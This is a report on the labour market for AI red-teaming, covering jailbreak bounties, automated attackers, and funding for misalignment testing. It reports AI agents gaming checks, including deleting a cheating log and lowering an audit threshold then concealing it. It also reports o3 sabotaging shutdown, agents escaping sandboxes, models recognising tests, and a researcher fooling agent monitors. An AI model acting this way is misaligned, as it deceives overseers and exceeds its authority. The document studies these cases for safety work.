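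The contestants had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. In normal use, it could have updated the filters and watched for accounts that repeatedly set them off.

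Anthropic later found that its filters were still vulnerable to attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or disguised the answer. Some of these attacks also made the model much less capable, lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A jailbreak like that might get past the filters but earn little, because Anthropic's current rules reward accurate answers.

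In 2026, Anthropic described a newer version of the filters that checks questions and answers together and monitors the model's internal activity. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak.

The $35,000 reward therefore looks hard to earn. If people find universal jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate, then finding none in 1,700 hours implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one per 570 hours. At $35,000 each, average pay would be at most about $62 an hour and could be close to zero. Smaller awards for partial success would raise it somewhat.

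### What contestants earn

Both Anthropic and HackerOne say 339 people took part in the second trial, so the $55,000 comes to about $162 each. Anthropic estimates they spent 3,700 hours, which makes the average pay just under $15 an hour.

Even this is an overestimate, because Anthropic counted only people who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demonstration, so the average payout was about $4 a person and at most $5.50 an hour.

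Hardly anyone earned the average, because four winners received all the money. The first team to find a universal jailbreak won $20,000, and the first contestant to pass all eight levels won $10,000. Anthropic had promised nothing to the other two winners but decided to pay them $25,000 in total.

Pay is concentrated this way because a company gains little from paying for the same flaw twice. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays once for several problems with the same underlying cause. A contestant who finds a jailbreak an hour after someone else may earn much less for equally skilled work.

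For someone who spends *h* hours on a contest and has a probability *p* of winning a prize *V*, the expected pay per hour is

*pV* / *h*

A contractor who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere gives up $2,000 by spending 40 hours on a contest, and would need a 10% chance of winning a $20,000 prize to break even. Few people are likely to have had odds that good in a field of 339.

The sponsor gets a much better deal than participants do. Anthropic paid four winners but also received the work of everyone who failed. Failed attempts are useful too. In the first trial, thousands of hours of them were the evidence that the filters worked. The rules of Anthropic's current program also let it use and publish participants' data indefinitely without owing them anything more.

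Contests with many smaller prizes spread the money more widely, but regular competitors may still not earn much. Forbes describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who made $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges, or less than $10 per challenge. If each took him half an hour, a figure made up for illustration, he earned less than $20 an hour. Most of his competitors probably made less.

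Prize money has grown since then. Gray Swan's largest contest yet offered $300,000 for prompt injections in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. If the contest attracted 464 people, as Gray Swan's earlier prompt-injection contest did, the average would be about $650 each. The work is also harder, because contestants now have to plant attacks in web pages and images that an agent might come across, which takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

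### Why people enter anyway

Some people enter because they enjoy it. The Blizzard engineer told Forbes that he began partly because it was funny to watch a model fail. Later, as people used AI to plan shootings and steal money, he came to see the work as important. Anthropic announced the cash prizes for its second trial two days after the trial began, so the earliest contestants started attacking the filters with no announced cash prize.

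Others want to build a reputation, which can bring in better-paid work. OpenAI invites a vetted list of red-teamers to its biology bounties, and Anthropic started its May 2025 round with people from its earlier program. Gray Swan now invites its top performers to work on paying clients' testing projects. It also runs private contests for the leading AI developers, open to vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. Some of these contests use models without safeguards.

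The jobs at Anthropic that value bounty experience ask for public evidence of it, and public contests are more useful for getting that evidence than private bounties. Anthropic published the names of the people who beat its second trial, and a winner can show that page to an employer. The current private program pays more for a universal jailbreak. Its participants may say that they were selected, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

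It is hard to say how often contests lead to jobs. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. He also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, and that the company has had to work hard to keep its community of contestants from shrinking, so he has a reason to encourage beginners. Gray Swan began offering training certificates in October 2026, and employers have had little time to judge their value.

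### Does anyone pay for unprompted misbehavior?

From August 5 to September 9, 2025, the research group Palisade ran a contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) reports that the contest received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The prizes totaled $3,750, or about $13 per submission. OpenAI would pay twice that total for one severe agent hijacking.

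In one winning entry, an agent was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it. When the game detected the cheating and created a file to record it, the agent tried to delete the file. In another, a checking tool rejected an agent's financial audit report for finding too few suspicious transactions. The agent lowered the threshold for what counted as suspicious from 10,000 to 1,000 and typed a new total into the report. When asked how it had done the task, it declined to say.

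Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Palisade was buying stories that would make the public more aware of AI risks, and its criteria included "viral potential". An AI developer would need different criteria, because it also has to fix failures that are dangerous but dull.

OpenAI's safety bounty might also cover some misalignment. It accepts reports of an agent taking "some potentially harmful action" not listed elsewhere if the harm is plausible and material, and the rule doesn't mention an attacker. A user whose agent deleted important files during an ordinary task could try to claim a reward. But OpenAI presents the program as protection against misuse and abuse, so it is unclear whether the claim would succeed. Anthropic's bounties for model behavior pay only for jailbreaks, in which a person deliberately tries to get past the safeguards.

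OpenAI set up a separate process for misalignment in September 2026, but outsiders can't use it to earn money. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask the company to publish it. In one of the first six cases, a model used access keys it had found exposed online, failed to get the earnings figures a user wanted, and made them up. An analyst quoted in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary.

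There is also a good argument for paying outsiders. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that if a careful developer's model causes harm, the cause will presumably be something the developer's own tests missed. It therefore argues that finding such flaws after release should be a high priority.

But the rules would be difficult to write, partly because "unprompted" is hard to define. People competing for a prize will adjust their instructions until the agent misbehaves, and Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that their contest allowed this. In the audit case, the instructions mentioned that the company needed a successful validation to close out the quarter. Judges would disagree about whether that was normal office pressure or a nudge to cheat. The agent also fixed a real bug in the audit tool, so part of what it did was helpful.

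Reproducibility requirements can also exclude rare behavior. Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow itself to be shut down. A rule requiring 50% reproducibility would exclude this finding, and a judge who repeated the test ten times would have a 48% chance of never seeing the sabotage. Without a reproducibility requirement, however, a contestant could run thousands of tests and submit the strangest result.

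Misalignment findings are also harder to price. Anthropic can grade a cyber jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, but misalignment can occur without an attacker. It is also unclear what counts as one bug. If a model falsely reports that it finished tasks in both banking and medicine, a company could treat this as two flaws or as a single tendency. The finder may not be able to suggest a fix, since that could mean retraining the model.

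A sponsor could avoid some of these difficulties by supplying the test. The bank might give contestants a copy of its agent, let them choose only from a fixed set of realistic workloads, and pay for any false complaint record that appeared in at least five of 100 new runs. Contestants would have little room to steer the agent, and the bank could check its own records to see whether a complaint was really settled. But this contest would cover only finished products. OpenAI found all six of its cases during training or evaluation, when outsiders usually have no access to the model.

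## Experiments comparing human and automated red-teamers

Contestants and contractors now compete with software that can produce a successful attack for a few cents. In experiments, this software is good at making huge numbers of attempts at a fixed goal. People still do most of the work of choosing the goal and checking whether an apparent success is real. But few experiments have compared skilled professionals with good software on equal terms.

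### How an automated attacker works

Suppose the bank wants to know whether customers can get its agent to refund more than $50. An attacking model generates several attempts, and the bank's agent responds to them. A judge, which can be another model or a simple program, scores the responses. The attacking model uses the scores to generate new attempts until one works or the budget runs out.

Feedback can help automated attackers a lot. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that succeeded about 37% of the time in its first round of tests involving customer-management software, and over 85% of the time within three rounds. Three independent tries with a 37% chance each would have produced at least one success only about 75% of the time, so the attacker was probably learning from its failures.

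| Stage | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Suggests possible harms | Choose which harms matter, get permission, write the instructions |
| Proposing attempts | Writes and varies attacks | Supply new ideas, notice when the attacks are all alike |
| Running them | Sends the attempts and records the answers | Build a safe copy of the system with realistic accounts |
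| Scoring | Rates each answer | Define a failure, check the judge's mistakes |
| Starting the next round | Revises attacks using the scores | Decide when to stop or change the goal |
| Reporting | Drafts reports, repeats old attacks after a fix | Group duplicates, rate severity, persuade the product team |

Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT to generate prompts, run attacks and score answers because it had too many products to test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still advise keeping people in the process, partly because existing tests only cover harms people have already thought of. For example, the team wanted to know whether a persuasive model connected to speech software could run a scam from start to finish, but no benchmark covered that. Their advice is based on the team's experience, not a measured comparison.

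The instructions people write also influence the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describes an experiment in which one automated attacker received 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real exercises. Across about 20,800 usable results, 21.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded slightly less often when the instructions defined the harm. Because there were only five original sets of instructions, other differences between them could explain these results.

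The experiment gives better evidence about the choice of harm, which the researchers varied deliberately. Switching to another type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching to another target model. If 15% of attacks succeed to begin with, those factors would raise the rate to about 18% and 19%. A bank that finds few failures may therefore have asked about the wrong harm. No human red-teamers took part, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to instructions in the same way.

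Scoring is difficult too, especially with agents. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that an answer that appears to comply does not prove the action happened, and that real effects may not show up in the answer. The bank's agent might announce a $500 refund it never made, or make one without mentioning it. Someone has to connect the judge to the payment records, or the attacker will spend its later rounds getting better at producing false announcements.

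Cheap attacks can also create a lot of checking work. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) puts the cost of generating a successful attack on an AI agent at no more than $0.10. If a contractor paid $50 an hour, the bottom of the range Trajectory Labs advertised, spent one minute checking each success, the checking would cost about $0.83, more than eight times as much as the attack.

### The largest comparison

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free site where users try to make protected models reveal secrets or break other rules. Users could attempt the 30 challenges by typing into a chat window or writing a program to send attacks. People who used any automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

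Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its users weren't just choosing easier ones. But they chose their own method, and someone who writes an attack program is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The average automated session had about 470 attempts, and the average manual one had eight. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of attempts to help decide which sessions were automated. Someone who tried twice and left would count as a manual failure.

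More than half of the "automated" cases also involved some manual work. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for automation alone. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining human creativity with automation. The success rates don't support this recommendation, but it may still be right, since people may have turned to automation only after failing at a hard challenge by hand.

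Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, though the ratio of their medians is nearly eight. The gap doesn't show that people are faster at the same task, because they have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in 90 seconds.

All the researchers worked at Dreadnode, which ran Crucible and sells automated red-teaming. The success rates are still useful because the site checked each solution automatically. Persistent people who used programs did better than a crowd of mostly casual users, but that is weak evidence of how a paid professional would do.

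### What AI help does for beginners

For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. Each student attacked a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes alone and for 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it.

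Students seem to have picked up some skill from the suggestions. The attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one. But 35 of the 71 students had no successes in either session.

Some of the improvement may also come from more generous judging, because students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked. In the assisted session, they did so after the software had assessed the exchanges and flagged 275 of 310 as failures. The students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they didn't accept every flag. But they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone, and no independent expert rejudged the answers.

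The students checked the reports even less. Of 160 reports that the AI drafted, they submitted 150 without changing a word. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". A trust-and-safety manager could use such a tool to help inexperienced staff find many more possible failures, but would need someone more careful to read the reports.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online retail. One described the job as already changed: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The interviewees wanted to know when an agent's attack techniques were last updated and whether they could replay a successful attack after a fix. One worried that AI-written prompts become too similar. To answer these questions, a tester needs to understand both the attacks and the software that generates them.

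### Why the results conflict

Whether human or automated red-teamers do better can depend on the target. OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on a prompt-injection test, according to Help Net Security, while Gray Swan's automated tester had no success against Claude Opus 4.5 in one setting. Results in ordinary computer security also vary by task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents solved about 10 percentage points more of the forensics challenges than people did. People did better at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

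The budget matters just as much. Suppose a skilled person has a 10% chance of success per attempt and an automated attacker has a 1% chance. If the attempts are independent and each side gets eight, the person has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once and the software has about an 8% chance. With 470 attempts, the software's chance rises to 99%. Giving both sides the same number of attempts will therefore favor people, while giving them the same amount of money will usually favor software. A fair budget for the bank would depend on how many tries a fraudster gets before the bank closes the account.

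The experiments also differ in how they judged success. Crucible checked for a secret code, so nobody had to interpret an answer, whereas Park and colleagues relied on students' opinions about what a shopping assistant should say. Software has an advantage in tests like Crucible's because it can check immediately whether an attempt worked.

Human skill varies the most. A student given 12 minutes is a poor substitute for the red-teamers who spent thousands of hours on Anthropic's classifier trials. Neither Mulla's nor Park's team compared experienced professionals with a current automated system under the same limits, the comparison employers would most want.

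### Cheaper tests and the demand for testers

Penetration testing is a useful parallel because automation is further along there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

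Running the model cost $168, roughly what a consultant who charges £1,000 a day would charge for an hour, but that isn't the price of a penetration test. The institute tested a version without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and there was no risk of interrupting service to real customers. The model also needed to find only one way in, while a client wants a reasonably complete list of weaknesses and a report on how to fix them.

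Vendors claim large time savings in AI red-teaming as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Dreadnode's agent running 674 attacks on a model in about three hours, while a person only set the goals and reviewed the results. Dreadnode says this cuts weeks of work to hours, but the case study timed only the agent.

Even if such claims are true, they don't settle what happens to jobs. The amount of human work is

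human days = number of tests × human days per test

Suppose a bank buys one test a year that takes 50 days of human work, and software cuts that to 10. If the bank still buys one test a year, it needs 80% less human work, and the software has mostly replaced the testers. If it starts testing every month, it needs 120 days of human work a year, more than twice as much as before, and each tester gets more done. But if the software cuts the human work to two days per test, even monthly testing needs only 24 days a year.

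Clients may start testing more often. ASAPP already tests its customer-service AI at every model update, and AI-security firms in the UK survey seemed to have a greater shortage of clients than of staff. Pay could still fall even if testing increases, because tools that help beginners also increase the number of people who can do the job.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgment and draws a parallel with content moderation. It warns that the push to automate may limit opportunities to expand and strengthen the human workforce. Whether employers follow this advice will probably depend on how much the software's mistakes cost them.

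### Can agents do alignment research too?

Misalignment researchers also face competition from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and compared scores on three to five public benchmarks.

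The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen's team combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

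For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five would cost about $128 over that time, plus the cost of training the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

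The agents had a big advantage, though, because they could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

In another of their experiments, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This may be worse news for researchers, because an experienced person's suggestion of where to start may add little once a failure has good benchmarks.

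The agents also needed supervision. Monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. The agents also needed benchmarks before they could start. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures often have none, and suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Misalignment red-teamers do that work now, so their work may be automated before long.

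Judging research seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), published by Anthropic in August 2026, tested whether 19 models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models did no better than they might have by guessing. Some models changed their answers when the proposals appeared in a different order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

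People also found the proposals difficult to judge. When Baig and colleagues first collected opinions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident. The final 92 pairs of proposals were also the easier ones, in which a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* calculated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that either people or models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

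Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a judgment that matches researchers' preferences could still be wrong. However, *rTaste* (2026), which tested newer models, also found that agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals.

### Which skills keep their price

None of these experiments measured wages, so they can only suggest which skills will stay valuable. Pay probably falls fastest for work where a program can score each attempt quickly. Rewording known attacks and drafting routine reports are the tasks most at risk, and they probably make up much of the hourly work that OpenTrain and Handshake advertise.

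Misalignment work isn't necessarily safer from automation than misuse work. Deception has public benchmarks, and agents could work on it much as they worked on jailbreaks. Checking a bank's complaint records for false entries would be harder to automate until someone had worked out how to tell a lie from a mistake and built a test for it.

The ability to invent new attacks can remain valuable after older attacks stop working, as they mostly had in CAISI's hijacking tests. However, automated attackers have improved since those tests.

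Subject knowledge also seems hard to replace. Microsoft's red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Language skills may be easier to replace. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, though Bullwinkel and colleagues are less sure it would carry over to languages with little training data. If the result holds for other models, clients may need fewer Dutch speakers to repeat English tests, but they would still need people who know what counts as a threat or an insult in a particular country.

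Good judgment about what to study is scarce, but it may be hard to prove to an employer, because even experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better. Beginners may have the most trouble, because employers need people who can check an agent's findings, and people have usually learned to do that through the routine testing that agents are taking over.

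## What contracts, grants and system cards show about misalignment red-teaming

In misalignment red-teaming, testers often don't know which failure to look for, because no user has requested the misconduct. This makes an agent's findings, which are already hard to check, even harder to check. Donors and governments fund much of this work. AI developers have begun to fund some of it, although one of the best-known testing groups refuses their money.

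### How the work differs

Suppose the bank tells its customer-service agent to clear 400 complaints by Friday, but 30 of them can't be resolved because the records are missing. To test how the agent handles those 30, someone has to invent the complaints, accounts and emails from colleagues, and make them consistent enough to seem real. The task also has to be long and difficult, because an agent that can easily succeed has little reason to cheat.

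METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The challenges mainly measured the agents' ability, but METR also recorded agents cheating. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

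While a jailbreaker tries to get a forbidden answer, a misalignment tester reads through everything the agent did and looks for conduct that nobody requested. METR rates each incident on two scales. "Overreach" is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sealed test environment. "Deceptiveness" covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. If the bank's agent makes an $80 refund without permission and reports it, it has overreached without deceiving anyone. If it marks the 30 complaints as settled and deletes the notes that show otherwise, the problem is mostly deception.

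METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

It is hard to show that the agent acted "knowingly", because it may have misread the complaints. One check is whether its mistakes mostly help it hit its target, since a careless agent should also sometimes leave a settled complaint open. Another is to run the same workload without the Friday deadline. If false entries appear in 12% of runs with the deadline and 2% without it, the deadline probably matters, but the agent may have rushed and made more honest mistakes.

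Models can also recognize a test and behave better because of it. If a model recognizes a test with probability *r*, and always behaves well when it does, then

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × true rate

An agent that falsifies records in 5% of real workloads, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those, will falsify records in only 1% of tests. In one study, Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models not to break rules secretly, then tried them in 26 evaluations set in places such as software projects and corporate offices. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. By the same arithmetic, o3's rate would have fallen just as far if the model had learned only to recognize 97% of the tests. That is unlikely, but the rates before and after training can't alone rule out that recognizing tests explains part of the fall.

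Even a real fall in covert actions might not mean much for more serious cases of scheming. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* calls willingness to take covert actions a "very easy subset" of the problem. On this view, the tests can show that a training method has failed, but passing them doesn't show that the method works on a model that hides its goals for longer.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need to see and change a model's internal activity, partly because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Testers did some of this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Outside testers can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them access.

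### Which misuse skills carry over

Security skills carry over best to attacks on monitoring systems. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, so METR thinks the same attack would be very hard for current models. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities.

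A penetration tester would find nearly all of this familiar, because a person attacks a piece of software and either triggers the alarm or doesn't.

Trust-and-safety analysts' experience with statistics, long records of behavior and report writing also helps. Skill at persuading a model is much less useful, because if a tester persuades the bank's agent to falsify a complaint, the tester has asked for the misconduct and the finding is a jailbreak. Knowing the coded language of extremists or scammers won't help much either.

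A content red-teamer would usually have to learn software engineering, to build the imitation workplace, and experimental design, to distinguish a motive from a mistake. Work on a model's internals also requires machine-learning research skills. METR seems to recruit from the same small pool as the AI developers, since its *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, METR's head, calls hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work, and says fundraising limits hiring because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. She is describing a shortage of suitable people at the pay donors can support, rather than a lack of interest in the work.

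### Why it might have few buyers

One argument that misalignment red-teaming sells poorly is that if a model escaped its developer's control, the losses could fall on almost anyone, so no single customer has a reason to pay the full cost of preventing an escape.

The failures are also rare or open to dispute. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated network attacks cost $168 a run, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000. Even then, the developer might say that the failure was a mistake.

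Even if the bank paid for the test, only the developer could retrain the model, and the developer also decides how much outsiders may see. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the concern in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that an auditor who publishes an unfavorable report may lose business.

Much of this applies to CBRN misuse too, so if the argument is right, CBRN red-teaming should have trouble finding private buyers as well.

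The part about losses was also more convincing before 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organizations' real systems. The victims of these incidents and the developers responsible were identifiable.

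Some failures affect customers even more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its new GPT-6.2 models took improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A bank choosing between two agents doesn't need a view on whether AI will escape human control to understand that figure, since an agent that exceeds its authority at work is a defective product.

### Who pays METR and Apollo Research

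METR depends on donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, part of a $38 million project with the research organization RAND. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. The $71 million may cover several years of spending, so METR's budget hasn't necessarily grown fivefold. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October.

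METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model access. It now also refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers. Barnes earlier described a looser rule that let METR accept money from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. OpenAI did not pay for METR's work on the Hugging Face incident.

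METR won't sell its services to AI developers, so its accounts can't show whether they would pay for them. But developers have given METR confidential information and staff time, which shows that they want the work, or at least the credibility it brings. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, equal to two years of work by one person. It isn't clear whether OpenAI is paying, so the agreement is evidence of demand for Apollo's skills but not of what they sell for.

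Other donors spread their money more widely. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI studies trends in AI as well as risks, so only part of that money is likely to fund work like misalignment testing. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth over $1 million in total, none for testing loss of control. Two of the grants, $500,000 to FAR.AI (a safety research nonprofit) and $200,000 to Apart Research, paid for tests of whether models manipulate people.

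Both manipulation grants support work for the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models. Founders Pledge says nonprofits needed the money before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In FAR.AI's tests, models complied with prompts to help persuade users toward violence. Although this is misuse rather than misalignment, the work still needed charitable funding.

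### What the European Union bought

The EU bought help with several risks in one tender, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, split into six lots, or separate contracts that organizations could bid for individually. The published breakdown comes from SamuelK (2025), *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who helps organizations apply for EU contracts.

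| Lot | Reported value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | €2 million | 22% |
| CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The six values add up exactly to the official total, so loss of control and CBRN probably had equal budgets. But CBRN and cyber offense together had more than twice the budget of loss of control.

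The Irish Times' *You should freak out* (2026) reports that the European Commission awarded contracts for work on loss of control to METR and Epoch AI in late 2025, and that it also hired EquiStamp, a US company that tests AI for vulnerabilities, for this work. The newspaper does not say who led the winning bid or how the money was divided. METR confirms that it has a contract on loss of control and says the contract is a small part of its income.

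FAR.AI leads the consortium for the CBRN lot, with two partners and three subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). One partner, SecureBio (2026), is a nonprofit that had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's CAISI. One subcontractor, EquiStamp, handles evaluation engineering. A company that builds tests can apparently work on either kind of risk.

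SamuelK had worried that these contracts would go to ordinary consultants who knew the paperwork but not the subject. That didn't happen for CBRN and loss of control, but the sociotechnical work did go to a consultancy, Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models.

None of this would support many red-teamers. The CBRN contract lasts three years. If the loss-of-control contract does too, it is worth €600,000 a year, enough to pay one or two researchers the salary OpenAI offers for its self-improvement role. Red-teaming is also only part of the job. Under the tender text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors would run workshops on how harm could occur, develop private tests, write a reporting template and brief officials on new developments. Red-teaming is among the services the AI Office can request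 as needed.

Other governments have bought more testing of models' capabilities than of their tendency to misbehave. Find Tender lists a UK AI Security Institute contract titled *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. A model's ability to act alone matters for loss of control, but measuring it doesn't show whether the model would misbehave. The institute also funds METR. Founders Pledge notes that a June 2026 US executive order directed the government to evaluate leading models' cyber capabilities before release.

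### Outside testers, counted by target

System cards are an imperfect guide to demand because they can credit an outside tester whether the developer paid, a donor paid or the tester worked in return for access. A tally of mentions therefore doesn't show how the work was funded. Gray Swan, a commercial business, counts 11 recent cards that mention it, while METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases under a policy of taking no payment.

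The access agreements that developers announced in the fall of 2026 show more clearly who tests what. They followed an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's four agreements, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's arrangement.

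| Outside group | Developer | Main target | Who pays the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Loss of control; company safety practices | METR's donors |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Safeguards and whether models act on human values | Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological misuse | Unclear |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Covert action against the developer | Unclear |
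| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one large training run | METR's donors |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear |

Five of the seven agreements are mainly about misalignment, one is about misuse and one covers both. These counts don't measure how much of each kind of testing developers buy, because the table leaves out their ordinary contracts for misuse testing with companies such as Gray Swan and Irregular. Anthropic also has evaluators besides SecureBio doing narrow reviews.

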